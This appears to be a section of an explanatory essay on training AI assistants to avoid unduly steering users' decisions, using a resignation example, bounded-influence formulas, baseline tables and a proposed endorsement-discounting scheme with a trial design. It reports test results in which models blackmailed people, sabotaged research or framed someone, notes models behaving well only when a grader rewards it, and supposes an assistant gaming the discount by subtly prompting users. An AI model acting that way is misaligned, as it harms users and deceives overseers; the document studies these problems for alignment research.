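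*Constructive Alignment* replaces the penalty with a fixed limit, called *bounded influence*. Let θₜ be a person's preferences at time t, π the system's way of acting, and π₀ a baseline for comparison. The system's influence at time t is the distance d between the preferences to expect under each:

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θₜ], E_π₀[θₜ])

The system must then satisfy

Σ Δ(t) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ_max at every t.

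B is a budget for total influence, and δ_max caps the influence at any one time. Suppose a user's wish to resign would stay at 4 out of 10 for three weeks under the baseline, but with the assistant it is 5, 6 and 5 in those weeks. The gaps of 1, 2 and 1 total 4, which is within a budget of 5, but the second week's gap of 2 exceeds a cap of 1.5.

The sum penalizes lasting changes heavily. If an assistant correctly tells a user about a payment for people who leave, and this raises their wish to resign by one point for 12 weeks, it uses 12 units of the budget. Pushing that wish up by three points only in the week they send their resignation letter uses 3 units. The formula also compares expected preferences, so random influence can cancel out. An assistant equally likely to push the user three points towards resigning or three points away would have no expected effect.

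A separate rule in *Constructive Alignment* could help with the first problem. It prohibits system behavior that is expected to increase the factual errors behind a person's preferences, and a developer could exempt changes that come from correcting such errors. A developer could fix the second problem by comparing the full range of likely preferences instead of the average. The proposal includes no experiments, so it doesn't establish how large B or δ_max should be for real people.

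### The choice of baseline

An assistant's measured influence on a user depends on the baseline. Suppose a user's wish to resign is 6 out of 10 after an assistant has offered to write the letter. The conversation can count as a strong influence or none at all, depending on the baseline chosen for how strong that wish would have been otherwise.

| Baseline | Wish to resign under the baseline | Measured influence |
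|---|---|---|
| The user talks to nobody | 4 | 2 |
| The assistant listens and lists several options | 5 | 1 |
| The user talks to a careers adviser | 6 | 0 |
| The user talks to a friend who hates the manager | 8 | 2 |

Carroll and colleagues chose a random feed because it removes the recommender's control over what people see. They admit it only approximates their ideal, a user who could consider all the available content. An assistant has no obvious equivalent, since random replies to a question about resigning would be useless and could still influence the user.

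*Constructive Alignment* suggests minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. It accepts that leaving people alone is a poor standard when their lives already involve addiction or discrimination. For example, a manager may have convinced an employee that nobody else would hire them. If the baseline is no intervention, an assistant that restored the employee's confidence would be using up its budget. If the baseline is what a good friend would say, the assistant might use none, but the developer would have to decide what that is.

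A developer could calculate influence under several baselines and investigate when the results differ. That would expose the assumption, but it wouldn't settle which baseline to train on.

### Written principles

Training on written principles avoids some of these measurement problems because it doesn't depend on users' ratings. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied it as a remedy for serious misconduct. In tests using fictional scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4 sometimes blackmailed people, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. The researchers trained versions of the model on different material and compared how often each version misbehaved.

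| Extra training material | Misconduct in the tests |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, in which the model also reasons about its values | 3% |
| A much larger set of the same kind | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | about 1% |

The advice conversations had little in common with the tests, because the user faced the temptation and the model only gave advice. They also needed only about one twenty-eighth as much text as the large set of scenarios. Claude drafted each reply and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of its constitution. Without this rewriting, misconduct stayed at 19%, so the quality of the reasoning seems to have mattered more than the subject.

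The researchers also tried using the reward model from RLHF to select the good examples from the test-like scenarios. This worked even worse than the simple filter that produced the 15% result. They think the reward model was poor at identifying good behaviour in such situations.

Principles could help training track endorsement because they can refer to things a rater doesn't see. A developer could teach an assistant that a "yes" to its own suggestion is weaker evidence of endorsement than a request the user thought of, and explain why, with examples about houses, holidays and medical treatment. The developer would hope that the assistant applied the same reasoning to a resignation. But Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail and similar misconduct, not whether users later stood by the advice they received.

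Alignment training can also carry over poorly to new situations. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios like the tests improved test results but not the results of separate audits. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such scenarios, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests but misbehaved far more often than later models in unfamiliar situations. Training on advice conversations did carry over to very different situations, but the researchers showed this on older models and mostly for flagrant misconduct. An assistant that handles every ethical dilemma well could still fail to notice that a user is only going along with a suggestion, which is a much subtler fault.

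The content of the principles also matters. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written specification before the usual alignment training. Two models given the same alignment training afterwards could adopt different values, depending on the specification. The people who write the specification therefore have great influence over the assistant, and its users may have none.

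The training needs relatively little data, but an assistant can satisfy it superficially. Kutasov and colleagues warn that a model may memorise the constitution without absorbing it. A model might also follow the principles only when it expects a grader to reward it for doing so, as the late version of o3 did with honesty.

### A proposal for combining the signals

Under one proposed scheme, written principles would set the assistant's basic conduct, such as mentioning alternatives when it raises a major decision. Immediate ratings would still guide most training, because they work well enough for tasks like writing spreadsheet formulas. For decisions with serious consequences, the developer would give approval less weight when the assistant had suggested the request, and would use later judgments to work out how much less.

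The developer would record who first raised each major decision. Three months later, an interviewer unconnected with the assistant would contact a random sample of the users who had approved the assistant's help. The interviewer would remind them how the idea arose and what else they could have done, and then ask whether they stood by the decision. Different people would hear the question in different words. If a share q of a group stood by their decisions, each immediate approval from that group would earn the assistant a credit of

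2q − 1.

An approval would count fully in the assistant's favor if everyone stood by their decision, not at all if half did, and against the assistant if fewer than half did.

Of the 100 unhappy employees in the earlier calculation, 60 would endorse resigning and 40 would not. Suppose everyone who gets a letter approves of it that evening, and the interviews correctly identify who endorses the decision.

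| What the assistant does | Letters approved that evening | Endorsed later | Not endorsed later | Total credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no offer | 34 | 30 | 4 | 26 |
| Offers a letter | 72 | 48 | 24 | 24 |
| Makes an offer designed to get a yes | 93 | 57 | 36 | 21 |
| Lists a letter among several options | 50 | 42 | 8 | 34 |

Counting approvals would favour the offer designed to get a yes. Applying the discount puts the list of options first and that offer last. This order depends on the figures, and an ordinary offer would score higher if it mostly reached people who wanted to leave but hadn't thought to ask for help.

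The discount alone doesn't deal with users who would be equally content to stay or resign, because they would stand by whatever the assistant had suggested. So the developer would also have the assistant withhold its offer from a random group of users, and later interview people from both groups, including those who never resigned. If people were just as satisfied without the offer, the developer would give it no credit, even if everyone who accepted it approved.

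An assistant could try to get around the discount by leading users to voice the idea themselves, for example by asking what they would do if they never had to see their manager again. The developer would have to count requests prompted this way as assistant-shaped, and the assistant might then learn to prompt more subtly. The assistant could also encourage people to defend their decisions over the following months. The company would pay for the interviews and would probably see fewer accepted offers, much as reranking made people less likely to choose the AI's paragraph.

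The discount would apply only in training. If a user confirmed they wanted to send a resignation letter, the assistant would still send it, no matter who first suggested resigning.

### A trial of the proposal

To test the scheme, researchers could randomly assign volunteers to one of three assistants. The first would be trained on immediate ratings and the second under the proposed scheme. The third would also be trained on immediate ratings, but would follow a rule never to propose a step that is hard to undo unless the user asks for ideas. This rule would require almost no extra resources, so the scheme would have to outperform it to be worth using.

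Three months after a volunteer discussed a major decision with an assistant, an interviewer who didn't know which assistant it was would ask whether the volunteer stood by what they did. The researchers would include volunteers who had made no change, since an assistant can also talk people out of a change they would have welcomed. They would pay everyone to answer, including people who had stopped using the assistant, so that the results didn't leave out those who were unhappy.

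If 70% of people stood by their decisions with one assistant and 75% did with another, the researchers would need about 1,250 answers per group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would have to recruit many more volunteers than that, because most people don't face a major decision in any given month.

The interviewers would also ask whether the assistant had obstructed the volunteers. If many felt that it had, even though they stood by their decisions more often, the scheme would have increased endorsement by making the assistant paternalistic. If they stood by their decisions no more often than people whose assistant followed the simple rule, developers should use the rule. The researchers should repeat the interviews after a year, because someone who resigned in March may still be living on their savings in June.
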